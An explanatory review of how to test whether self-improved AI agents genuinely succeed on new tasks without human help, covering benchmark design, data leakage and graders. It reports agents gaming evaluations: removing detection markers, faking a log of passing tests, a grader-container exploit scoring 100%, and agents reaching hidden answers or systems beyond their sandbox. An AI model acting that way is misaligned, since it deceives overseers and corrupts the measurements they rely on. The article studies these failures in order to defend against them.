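# Testing whether a self-improved AI agent succeeds on a new task without human help

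## What the test asks, and why a rising score does not answer it

Self-improving AI agents are programs that change parts of themselves, try the changed version on a set of tasks and keep the changes that raise the score. Researchers have built many of them in the past few years, often for writing software, and usually cite a score that rises during a run as evidence that an agent works. A rising score does not show whether the agent would also do better on a task that was not used in the run, or whether it would do so without human help. To find out, researchers need to test the agent on a new task, compare it with its original version, and record what people did while it worked.

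### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text, and retains nothing from one call to the next. To repair a bug in a large program, it needs instructions, a way to open files and run commands, somewhere to keep notes, and code that feeds each command's result back to it and determines when to stop. Together, these are the *harness* (some writers say "scaffold"), and the model and harness make up an *agent*.

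*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines the agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Σ is the harness, with its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Under the survey's definition, an agent improves itself when running it produces a signal, such as a test result or a proposed edit, and an update rule uses that signal to make a lasting change to θ or Σ. Notes that the agent makes for one task and then discards do not count. A *self-improved agent*, then, is one whose prompts, memory, tools, code or weights have been changed by an automated loop that the agent or a copy of it drives. Its *parent* is the version before the improvement under test.

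### The loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests rewrites by trial instead. The system starts with a deliberately simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running shell commands, and a tool that can show a file or overwrite it whole. The model's weights never change, but the rest of the agent is Python code, which the agent can edit.

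At the start of each round, the system randomly draws a version to modify from an archive of earlier versions. Each version has a weight of s/(1 + n), where n is the number of working offspring it already has and s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) grows with its benchmark score α. A version that solves half its tasks but has nine working offspring has a weight of 0.050, about the same as a version with none that solves a fifth of its tasks (0.047). A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the chosen version failed, along with the benchmark's private tests for that task, and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The chosen version carries out the request on its own code, producing a child version.

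The system scores each child in stages because scoring is expensive. On the larger of the two benchmarks, a child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and if it then scores above 40% and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140. Working children join the archive, and the system discards the rest, roughly half of all it produces. A run lasts 80 rounds, and one such run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The winning lineage gained several features, including an editor that can replace a single passage instead of a whole file and a rule to try again when a fix is empty or changes only test files.

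*Tuning tasks* are tasks whose results the loop could see or that were used to select among versions. *Promotion* is the decision to let a modified agent replace the current one. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no single moment of promotion, because old versions remain available as parents. Its score instead determines how often a version is used as a parent and which version counts as the best. Promotion is simpler in AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, each because its average grade beat the current agent's. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

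### What the headline scores measure

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must resolve real issues from open-source Python projects so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later version 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score began at 14.2% and reached 30.7%. These two increases are evidence about different questions.

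Both SWE-bench scores come from tasks used for tuning. The version that reached 50.0% was selected for its results on those same tasks, so the figure shows that the loop can greatly raise the score it is tuning, nearly to the 51.0% that OpenHands, an agent designed by people, achieved on the 200 tasks the run drew on. It does not measure how the agent performs on other tasks.

The two Polyglot scores come from the full benchmark, most of which the loop never used. On the 50 tuning tasks, whose results guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24.0 points. The gain on the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks, was 16.5 points, or about a third smaller. That fraction is imprecise because each tuning task is worth two points, and the gap also varies. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of a successor system in the same setting, with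 median scores rising by 20.0 points on the tuning tasks and 18.3 on the full benchmark. No one could have calculated either gap from the tuning score alone.

Two results missing from the abstract are more relevant here. The agent tuned on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, and the agent tuned on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, against 20.0%. Neither run used the other benchmark. Some of the improvement evidently carries over to a new benchmark, though the gain on SWE-bench was only 4.5 points, compared with 30 from tuning on it directly.

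Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that the improvement was fully autonomous, "without human intervention". The design supports this claim, since code does the choosing, prompting and scoring. They also write that they monitored the agents' performance and code changes, which is sensible and need not have changed anything. But a record of what people did during the two weeks, including any restarts and repairs, would be stronger evidence than a description of the design.

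### Three ways for a score to go up

A score may rise because the agent has become more able. A better editing tool helps with almost any program, so an agent that has built one can do more than its parent could. But the rise in score can overstate the gain in ability. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, agents had to predict whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper, and the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that part of the early rise came from the agent learning to use the right format.

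The agent may instead have become fitted to its tuning tasks. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a gain self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks that the agent never met during refinement, and "task fitting" to the extent that it stays confined to the training instances. Most real gains will be a mixture of the two. In one of their experiments, on a game called Combat, an agent that met a new random instance each time went from 0.597 to 1.433 on unseen instances, while one that met the same instance repeatedly reached only 0.772. On another game, Hero, repeating the instance did no such harm at the same difficulty (0.100 against 0.085). *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains from evolving a harness shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

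Fitting can raise a score even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose a loop produces 80 equally good versions, each with a one-in-five chance of solving any given task, and scores each version once on 50 tasks. The average version solves 10, but the luckiest will solve about 17, so the best score rises from 20% to about 34% with no change in ability. Luck cannot explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, since its winning version kept most of that gain on the full Polyglot set, but it inflates every score measured on the tasks used for selection. In the most extreme form of fitting, the agent changes the measurement. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the output of tools they had not used, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented output.

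The third explanation is that people did part of the work and the agent got the credit. This worry predates language models. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 critique by Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors, hold that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. *Hyperagents* reports a modern example of how large the human share can be. Applied unchanged to the paper-review task, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached a median test score of 0.0 over five runs, although the 95% interval extended up to 0.510. The researchers then rewrote by hand the fixed mechanism that tells the system what to improve, and the median became 0.590. A chart of the second set of runs would accurately show an agent improving itself, but the difference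 between the two sets came from the researchers' change. They disclosed that change and made it before the runs began. Help that is given during a run and leaves no trace in the result is a harder case.

### The three requirements

A self-improved agent passes the test if it outperforms its parent on a new task without human help. All three conditions must hold in the same runs, so an agent that works unaided on old tasks and succeeds on new ones with help has not passed.

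A *fresh task* is one that influenced neither the agent's changes nor the choice among its versions. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that act in the physical world, followed several tasks whose results never prompted a revision. On one of them, an object transfer task, the agent reached 10 successes in 10 attempts by the fourth round. But those tasks were still used to check each new version, so the paper claims transfer without direct feedback, not complete exclusion from development. Similarly, in AIDE², the agent under revision never saw its private grades, but those grades were used to choose among versions. Srikanth and colleagues accept that such grades cannot establish generalisation by themselves, and they used four outside benchmarks to test it. A fresh task may still closely resemble the tuning tasks. It is *out of distribution* only if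 it differs from them in kind, and how different it should be is a separate decision.

An *intervention* is any human action after the start of a run that can affect its outcome, and a *rescue* is an intervention without which the run would have failed. Some cases are disputed, such as restarting a crashed server. A *hidden rescue* is a rescue that is not disclosed with the reported result, whether deliberately or by oversight.

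An invented example shows why the test needs every requirement. Suppose a company's agent repairs accounting software and has spent a month rewriting its own harness.

- **No gain over the parent.** Engineers write forty new bugs, leave the agent alone with them, and it fixes 31. Then someone thinks to run the parent on the same forty, and it fixes 31 as well. The bugs were easy.
- **No fresh task.** The improved agent fixes 31 of forty bugs and its parent 19, with nobody near the keyboard in either case. The forty bugs are the ones that the loop had used all month to choose among sixty versions.
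- **A rescue.** The bugs are new, and the count is again 31 against 19. In fifteen of the successful runs, however, an engineer saw the agent working in the wrong file and typed the name of the right one; left alone, it would have failed all fifteen. Its unaided count is 16, which is worse than the parent's.

Each of these companies could publish "31 out of 40" without writing a false word.

The three-part test combines practices from several literatures and is not an established standard. Comparing an agent with an earlier version and testing it on held-out tasks are ordinary machine-learning methods, while recording human help belongs more to the study of how autonomous systems work under supervision. SelfImprove-Bench covers the first two requirements, since it compares the final agent with the initial one on the same unseen instances. Xu and colleagues' table comparing it with thirteen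 earlier evaluations has columns for three kinds of transfer and for analysis of the agent's modifications, but none for human help.

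## How far the fresh task should lie from the tuning tasks

A fresh task can be so close to the tuning tasks that an agent succeeds by repeating what it did before, or so remote that nothing it learned could help. A gain on close tasks is weak evidence of a gain on remote ones. Xu and colleagues designed SelfImprove-Bench to measure how gains change as test tasks get further from the tuning tasks.

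### The design of SelfImprove-Bench

The benchmark has six games, two each for planning, reasoning and exploration. The planning games are Farm, in which the agent writes a day-by-day plan for buying seeds, planting and selling, and Combat, in which it plays cards through a series of fights while trying to save health and gold. The reasoning games are Hero, a text adventure whose rules the agent must infer from demonstrations, and Sweepmine, a form of Minesweeper. In the exploration games, the agent works from screenshots to collect resources in a browser version of Minecraft (MC) or steer a ball out of a maze (Astray).

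A program generates most tasks from a game, a difficulty from 1 to 5, and a random seed. A Farm task of difficulty d has 2d + 2 crops, 4d + 4 plots and 4d + 4 days, so the easiest farm has 4 crops and 8 days and the hardest has 12 crops and 24 days. The researchers can therefore choose how much harder a test task is than a tuning task. They distinguish five levels, G0 to G4. The last column below shows in how many cases the published score rose.

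| Level | Test task, compared with the tuning tasks | Score rose in |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The same instance, replayed | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | A new instance of the same game and difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | A harder instance of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same capability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different capability | 5 of 8 |

The eighteen cases pair each of six games with each of three self-improvement methods. ACE keeps a growing playbook of written advice. AHE edits the prompt, the tools and the code of the harness. HyperAgents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has an improver that edits the agent's whole code repository. All three use the same language model as the agent's backbone, and its weights never change.

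During a run, the agent plays one tuning task, receives a record of the game with its score, revises its harness and moves on to the next task. It cannot open the benchmark's code or start a game by itself, and the held-out tasks are not used to choose among versions. The generator creates the held-out tasks first, then rejects any tuning task whose description is identical to that of a held-out task. The description includes the random seed, so a tuning task could still be the same game as a held-out task if two different seeds produced it. This could matter for the smallest Sweepmine board, which has only 2,300 possible layouts, but hardly for a level 3 board, which has about 450 million.

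### What happened to the gains

Performance on new instances improved in 16 of 18 comparisons. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, 16 or more rises would occur less than once in a thousand tries. At G3 there were nine rises, seven falls and two ties, as expected if tuning on a sister game made no difference on average. At G4, Xu and colleagues tested only HyperAgents, which improved in five of eight comparisons. Under the same assumptions, five or more rises would occur about 36% of the time.

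A different baseline helps explain the eight falls at G0, where an agent ought to do best because it has already played the game. From G1 onwards, Xu and colleagues compare the final agent with the one that began the run. At G0, they compare the agent at the replay with the agent just before it first met that instance. That earlier agent may already have gone through several revisions. AHE's baseline on Combat, for example, was 1.065 at G0 and 0.674 at G1. G0 therefore measures whether later revisions make the agent worse at a game it has already played, so it does not fit neatly as the nearest point on a scale of distance.

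The Combat results give the best clue to why a gain survives on harder tasks. On new instances, AHE's score rose from 0.674 to 1.427 and HyperAgents' from 0.597 to 1.433, while ACE's rose only from 0.533 to 0.592. AHE and HyperAgents had each written a solver that searches possible plays for the one that preserves the most health, whereas ACE had written advice to compare plans by remaining health. A solver can handle a long series of fights as well as a short one, which is probably why AHE and HyperAgents also made large gains at G2, from 0.301 to 1.196 and from 0.233 to 1.314.

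Xu and colleagues also report that rankings can reverse on harder tasks. On Farm, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE at G1 (1.179 against 1.080) and behind it at G2 (0.942 against 1.069). The final scores do reverse, but AHE had started at 1.073 on the harder G2 farms and self-improvement left it slightly worse, so its lead there came from its original harness. When the three methods are ranked by the share of the remaining gap they closed, their order is the same at G1 and G2 in all four games with generated test tasks. The order changes only in MC and Astray, which have five test tasks each. AHE's fall from 1.000 to 0.600 on the harder MC tasks could come from one or two of those tasks.

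Transfer between sister games depended on the direction. After tuning on Hero, all three methods did better on Sweepmine, by 0.100, 0.168 and 0.178. After tuning on Sweepmine, all three did worse on Hero, but by at most 0.027, so it is safer to conclude that the tuning did not transfer than that it did harm.

At G4, the HyperAgents version tuned on Farm scored higher on Hero than the version tuned on Hero. This result is less impressive because tuning on Hero had lowered the Hero score from 0.100 to 0.085.

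### The Headroom-Closed Index

A rise of 0.1 is worth more to an agent that was nearly perfect than to one that had everything to learn. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues use the Headroom-Closed Index (HCI), which they take from earlier work by Duan and colleagues. It divides the gain by the distance between the starting score and a reference score:

HCI = (after − before) / (reference − before)

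On Farm at G1, the published figures fit a reference of 1.179. ACE rose from 0.997 to 1.145, gaining 0.148 out of a possible 0.182, which gives an index of 81.3%. AHE fell from 1.105 to 1.080, losing 0.025 when it had 0.074 left to gain, which gives an index of −33.8%.

The AHE figure makes a small loss look like a serious failure because the denominator is even smaller. Had ACE lost the same 0.025, its index would have been −13.7%. The effect is worse on MC at G0, where AHE dropped from 0.903 to 0.728 with a reference of 1. That loss of about 0.175 gives an index of −179.4%, but from ACE's starting score of 0.162 it would have given about −21%. AHE's larger fall on the harder MC tasks, from 1.000 to 0.600, has no index because the denominator is zero. When an agent starts close to the reference, ordinary variation between runs will produce extreme percentages, and the results table has no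 error bars to show how large that variation was.

The source of the reference also matters. According to the appendix, the researchers score a single Farm task by dividing the agent's profit by that of a simple search program, which each day fills as many plots as it can afford with one crop. A mixture of crops can earn more, so agents can score above 1. The Farm index must use a different reference, because with this one ACE's gain at G1 would be about 4,900%, and AHE's loss would become a gain of 23.8%, since AHE began above 1.

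The value that fits, 1.179, is HyperAgents' own final score. Xu and colleagues do not define the reference, but the published numbers imply the same practice for Combat at G1 and G2. The implied reference is about 1.297 for the harder farms, a score none of the three methods reached, and 1 for the other four games.

HyperAgents' 100% on Farm at G1 therefore means only that it finished first of three. Farm may still be unsolved, and nobody has shown what the best possible plan would earn. If a stronger method scored 1.3, HyperAgents would drop to 52.0% and ACE to 48.8%, though neither had changed. For the same reason, an agent can exceed 100%, as HyperAgents did when its Combat-tuned version scored 1.191 on Farm and received 109.2%. The index also doesn't show that ACE gained more on Farm than HyperAgents did (0.148 against 0.131). Reports of the index should include the two scores and the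 reference beside it.

### Why distance has no agreed measure

Suppose the invented company whose agent repairs accounting software tuned it only on small bugs in an invoicing program. The next task might be a similar bug in another programming language, which changes the surface. It might be a bug spread over ten files, which changes the difficulty, or a request to design a new database, which needs another skill. The company might also take away the debugger, or change the feedback by replacing the automated tests with a customer who complains a week later. Each of these changes moves the task further from the tuning set, but there is no common scale for comparing them. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead lists changes in the policy, the model, the task and the hardware.

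Results from SelfImprove-Bench suggest that a single scale of distance between tasks may not exist. Gains transferred from Hero to Sweepmine but not from Sweepmine to Hero, whereas an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. Examining the changes themselves also didn't help much in predicting transfer. Xu and colleagues had a language model label every change that survived to the end of a run, and it classified 91% of AHE's changes on Hero as specific to that game. The agent with those changes still gained 0.168 on Sweepmine.

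A task can be new to the improvement loop but already covered in the backbone model's training data. That data presumably includes a good deal about Minesweeper, for example. If the loop adds an instruction to write down the rules before moving, the agent may improve at Minesweeper without ever being tuned on it, because the instruction leads it to use what the model learned in training. That is a real gain for a buyer, but it is poor evidence that the agent learned something general from its tuning tasks.

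Randomly dividing a benchmark into tuning and test tasks controls none of this. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, likewise objects that nobody can reliably attribute a later gain to experience if the split isn't based on some notion of transfer. Two other benchmarks replace the random split with explicit rules, which differ greatly from each other.

### EvoAgentBench: a shared procedure

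In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) want test tasks that an agent could not solve from memory but to which its experience is relevant. Their unit is the "Ability", a reusable procedure and the conditions under which it applies. In one programming task, an agent looked for rotations of a very long string by copying the string at every position, and ran out of time. The Ability extracted from that failure is to use a matching algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the string.

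Gao and colleagues looked for such procedures by running three language models on 2,605 tasks from four existing benchmarks, covering web research, programming puzzles, software repair and professional office work. Another model read the attempts and wrote 7,326 descriptions of procedures. Three models then voted on which descriptions meant the same thing, and human experts settled every vote that was not unanimous. Merging the matching descriptions left 170 Abilities. A task can enter the test set only if it shares at least one Ability with a tuning task. The final split has 528 tuning tasks and 267 test tasks.

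The rule makes a failure informative because the tuning tasks contained something useful that the agent did not use. Gao and colleagues checked whether the tuning tasks were useful with a condition they call Anchor. They gave agents written skills drawn only from the tuning tasks, and used the benchmark's own labels to pick the right skill for each test task. Anchor raised the score in all 24 combinations of model, harness and domain, with average gains of 5.8, 10.5 and 7.5 points for the three models. Anchor is not a self-improving agent, because it selects skills using labels that an agent would not have.

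The three automatic methods did less well. Memento retrieves the most similar past case, ReasoningBank retrieves strategies distilled from past attempts, and GEPA evolves one prompt for all tasks. Their average changes ranged from −2.4 to +5.7 points, and they lowered the score in 17 of 72 combinations in total. Many of those losses are smaller than the standard errors, which are between 2 and 6 points, but with Memento, a small model's success rate on software repair fell from 45.8% to 9.5%.

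Gao and colleagues concede that the models may have seen some of the source benchmarks during training. They argue that this shifts the absolute scores but leaves the comparison fair, since every condition uses the same model. That holds as long as the earlier exposure helps all conditions equally, which it would not if an evolved prompt made a model better at recalling memorised answers. They also chose test tasks that left room for improvement, so the size of the gains is specific to this split.

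### SEAGym: a different subject

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses two test sets, one near the tuning tasks and one far from them. Agents improve themselves on 80 tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, and from the mathematics and physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. The near set has 55 unseen tasks from the same sources. The far set, which the researchers call out of distribution, has 80 HLE questions on computer science, AI and engineering. The researchers use a separate validation set of 35 tasks to pick the version they report.

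ACE and AHE appear here too, along with TF-GRPO, which compares groups of attempts at the same task and stores written lessons from them. The results below are for one backbone, with percentages converted into numbers of tasks solved.

| Method | Validation (35) | Near set (55) | Far set (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 14 → 20 | 22 → 27 | 18 → 23 |
| ACE | 13 → 14 | 17 → 19 | 18 → 20 |
| TF-GRPO | 11 → 17 | 17 → 19 | 21 → 19 |

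AHE and TF-GRPO both gained six tasks on validation, but their results differed on the far set. This is the experiment's clearest sign that a validation score cannot replace a test on distant tasks. However, the far results depend on only a handful of questions. In four AHE runs that differed only in the number of tasks between updates, the agent solved 21, 22, 23 and 23 of the 55 near tasks before any change. An unchanged agent's score can thus vary by two tasks, which is as much as ACE gained or TF-GRPO lost on the far set.

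Changing the model also moves the test away from the tuning conditions. A harness that AHE evolved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised GLM-5.1's score on the near set by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. When AHE evolved a harness with GPT-5.4 itself, GPT-5.4 gained 5.5 points on the near set and lost 7.5 on the far set.

One run shows why a far test should be paired with a near test. Zheng and colleagues repeated the AHE experiment with tuning tasks from HLE alone. An intermediate version solved 20 of the 80 far questions, three more than the starting agent, but the final version solved none. The final version also scored zero on the near and validation sets, so the last revisions had probably broken the harness. With only the far results, this would have looked like a failure to generalise.

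### Matching the distance to the claim

The three benchmarks would classify the same pair of tasks differently. SEAGym separates a physics question from an engineering question in HLE. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, the two could be closely related if both reward the same way of checking an answer, and on SelfImprove-Bench's ladder they might count as two tasks for one capability. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of "out-of-distribution gains" unless it states the rule that separated the tasks.

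The claim that the test has to support is a more useful guide. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call it a "scope gap" when researchers make a claim about open-ended domains but test it only on benchmarks that a program can score. If the accounting company claims that its agent has become better at repairing its own invoicing program, new bugs in that program are far enough, and some should be harder than the ones used for tuning. If it claims that the agent has become a better programmer, the test needs other kinds of software and other kinds of work. A claim of general improvement needs several sets of tasks, each far from the tuning tasks in a different way, because success on one set would not show that the agent can succeed on the others.

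Many studies do not test even at the nearest level. Chen and colleagues coded 90 studies of recursive self-improvement and found that 60% reported a test on tasks not used in selection. In a random sample of studies that a human coder read independently, the share was 45%.

### Limits of the evidence

Xu and colleagues chose games because they could control the difficulty and generate fresh instances at will, and they present the benchmark as a complement to real-world tests. Games have explicit rules and automatic scores, and many of the settings in which agents now improve themselves have them too. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The results from Farm and Combat probably apply more to systems of that kind than to agents that draft contracts or advise patients.

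Some levels of the ladder also have few tasks. The test tasks for MC and Astray come from another benchmark's fixed evaluation set, so the researchers could not set their difficulty as they did for Farm.

Finally, the experiments with all three benchmarks change only what surrounds the model. Xu and colleagues left out weight training because edits to prompts and code are easier to read and to test repeatedly. Weight training could behave differently when the new task is far from the tuning tasks, since the model uses the same weights for every task, whereas an agent can ignore a playbook entry about farming when it plays Minesweeper. *S3Gym* includes weight training, along with interaction histories and summarised memories, and reports that improvement depended heavily on the task and often failed to transfer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* examines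 models that learn from their own supervision, mainly on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying and the researchers can set the difficulty.

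## Keeping the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach

Even a task that differs from the tuning tasks as much as the claim requires is useless as a test if the agent can get the answer or influence its own grade. The answer may be in the model's training data, on the web, in the history of the program under repair, or in the notes and code that the agent saved while improving itself. The agent may also be able to influence its grade if it can read or change the grader. Each of these five routes needs its own countermeasure, and each countermeasure has a drawback.

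### Answers in the training data

The human fixes for SWE-bench's problems are public, as are the projects they come from. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

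For the audit, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix, and a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes or problem statements. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The audit shows that answers leaked but not how many, because OpenAI published examples without a count of the problems each model could recall.

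In the audit, engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82. OpenAI picked those problems because models often failed them, so the percentage does not apply to all 500. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Such a fault can expose leakage, because an agent that has never seen the fix is unlikely to guess the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it referred in its reasoning to the software release that introduced the parameter the tests required.

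OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

The simplest countermeasure is to use tasks written after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The next model may have trained on these tasks, so they need to be replaced over time. Even a new bug can closely resemble an old one with a public fix.

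Private tasks stay useful longer but are expensive to produce, and outsiders cannot check them. SWE-bench Verified needed about 5,100 expert reviews, and at least 82 faulty problems still got through. Automating task creation takes a lot of computation instead. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn recent research papers into 210 tasks with automatic graders. In the main run, each accepted task took a median of 170 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and 79% of accepted tasks had needed repairs.

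If a program can generate tasks, it can make new ones from secret random seeds with almost no extra work. The generator must compare the tasks themselves, because comparing only their descriptions, as Xu and colleagues do, can let the same game through twice. With 20 tuning boards and 20 test boards of the smallest Sweepmine size, the two sets would share at least one layout about 16% of the time. Comparing the finished boards would catch these duplicates. The seeds also need protection. The program derives every test seed from one root seed by a fixed rule, so anyone with the program, its settings and that root seed can rebuild the whole test set.

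### Answers within reach during the run

Cutting off the network keeps an agent from looking up the answer, but an agent that relies on a hosted model must still connect to that model. Wang and colleagues ran their agents in containers (isolated software environments with their own files and programs) that could reach only the model's address. This restriction also blocks online documentation and software packages, so an agent's score may understate what it could do in an ordinary office. Researchers can put the permitted material inside the container, but they must then decide in advance what the agent will need.

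A repository's history is easier to overlook. If the accounting company builds its test from bugs that it repaired last year, the history may still contain the repairs, and an agent that reads it will find them. Deleting the whole history would also remove the explanations of why earlier programmers wrote the code as they did. It is better to keep the history up to the buggy version used in the test and delete everything later, including other branches that contain the repair.

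Saved memory is a particular problem for self-improved agents. Answers leaked through the training data can also help the parent, because both versions often use the same model. But an answer the agent saved in its notes during self-improvement helps only the improved version, so it looks like a gain over the parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes changes reads the private tests for a failed tuning task, so details of those tests could end up in the agent's code.

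The surest protection is to freeze the agent before anyone writes the test tasks. If the tasks are older than the frozen agent, researchers have to search its prompts, notes and code for the tasks' names, wording and solutions. This search takes time, can miss paraphrases, and can't cover changes to the model's weights, which nobody can read as text. Researchers should also restore the agent to its frozen state after each test task, unless they want to measure learning from one task to the next.

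### Graders that the agent can influence

An agent that can control its grade can score well without finding the answer. *Veritas* (2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its submitted code could modify, and then relied on the output.

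The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that an agent wrote a false log of passing tests it had never run. A false log does not change a SWE-bench score, because the hidden tests run on the code itself, but it could mislead a person or model that grades from the agent's own account. Fabrications like this prompted the side experiment in which an agent removed the detection markers.

Agents can also write bad tests without faking anything. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models improve programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and its tests. The researchers then scored the programs in a hidden evaluation, where the games behaved slightly differently, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action.

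All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest had a perfect self-score but earned 0 points, compared with 68.4 for random play. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored the game's minimum of −21, only 0.3 points below random play, so they are better evidence of failure to learn than of decline. The altered game behaviour may also account for part of the gap. Even so, the Seaquest result shows that a self-score can't serve as the final result.

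Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any rule that decides from what the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of what the agent sees after a harmless and a harmful change. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If it is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 40%. The limit matters little when the agent's tests do separate good changes from bad ones, because the distance is then large.

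SEAL is a hidden audit that compares each new version of the agent with the current one. It rejects the new version if the score falls by more than a set margin, and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. The final evaluation uses different instances from the audit. On Breakout, the average final score of Gemini-3-Flash's programs rose from 7.9 without the audit to 30.0 with it, and the averages for all six models in this comparison improved. When the agent could see the audit scores, five of the six averages were lower than when the scores were hidden, and one was unchanged. Each average comes from only three runs, and in some cases those runs vary widely.

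The case for secrecy looks weaker in a smaller experiment that gave every condition the same number of proposed changes. Programs averaged 7.7 with no check, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could block a change, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Most of the benefit came from keeping a good version when a proposed change was worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for hiding the final evaluation than for hiding every promotion decision.

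A hidden test can still have a poor grader. Chen and colleagues require that the test tasks played no part in selection and, separately, that the grader is free of the development judge's systematic errors. They cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while its accuracy on a hidden exact-match check stayed the same. If the accounting company used the same language model to select versions and to grade the final test, testing on new bugs would not correct that model's systematic errors.

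### The sealed design of RSI-Bench

*RSI-Bench*, now at version 0.1, lists 110 tasks in 15 fields and separates the agent's workspace from the grader. In one task, the agent must write a program that plays the number puzzle 2048 well on unseen random seeds.

1. The agent's container starts with the task instructions, a weak working program, the visible data and a research procedure that is the same for every task.
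2. The agent rewrites the program, checks it on the visible data, saves the version and tries again for as long as its budget allows. The visible data is its only source of feedback.
3. Only the finished product leaves the container. Depending on the task, this is a method, a set of model weights or a harness.
4. A fresh container with no network connection receives the product. The scoring code and the hidden data are here, and neither has ever been in the agent's container.
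5. The product runs once on the hidden data, and that run determines the score. The scale has four reference points: 0 for the weak program, 0.3 for a reference solution, 0.6 for a state-of-the-art solution and 1 for an upper bound.

Before a task enters the benchmark, one reviewer looks for answers that an agent could look up or remember. Another reviewer reads a full record of an agent's attempt to see whether the score changed for a real reason. To test a self-improved agent with this design, researchers would put the agent and its parent through the same five steps.

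The benchmark's website lists no authors. It has the same subtitle as RSI-Exam, which Wang and colleagues credit to Aiming Lab, so the two are probably the same benchmark. *RSI-Env* (2026) also cites an "RSI Bench" by Mahmoud and colleagues, which appears to be a different benchmark.

Even with this separation, an agent could still get the answers. It is unclear from the public description of RSI-Bench whether the agent has web access while it works. One task uses graphs from DIMACS, a public collection that researchers have studied for decades, so a model might already know good answers. The submitted product also runs in the grader's container, and if it is a program, it could read the answers there unless the grader prevents it. Wang and colleagues deal with this in RSI-Forge by loading the test data into memory and deleting the copy on disk before the submitted code starts.

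Some agents still got past the isolation. A language model read the records of 480 runs, each consisting of three successive sessions, and found 22 runs in which agents had accessed hidden material or another run's graded record. Excluding those runs changed no model's median score by more than 0.006 on a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the target 1, but the search could only find access that left a trace. In 4 of the 68 tasks where an agent beat the reproduced method from the source paper, at least one successful session involved such access. In July 2026, agents under evaluation also reached systems outside their test environments, so researchers need to monitor the isolation during a run as well as design it.

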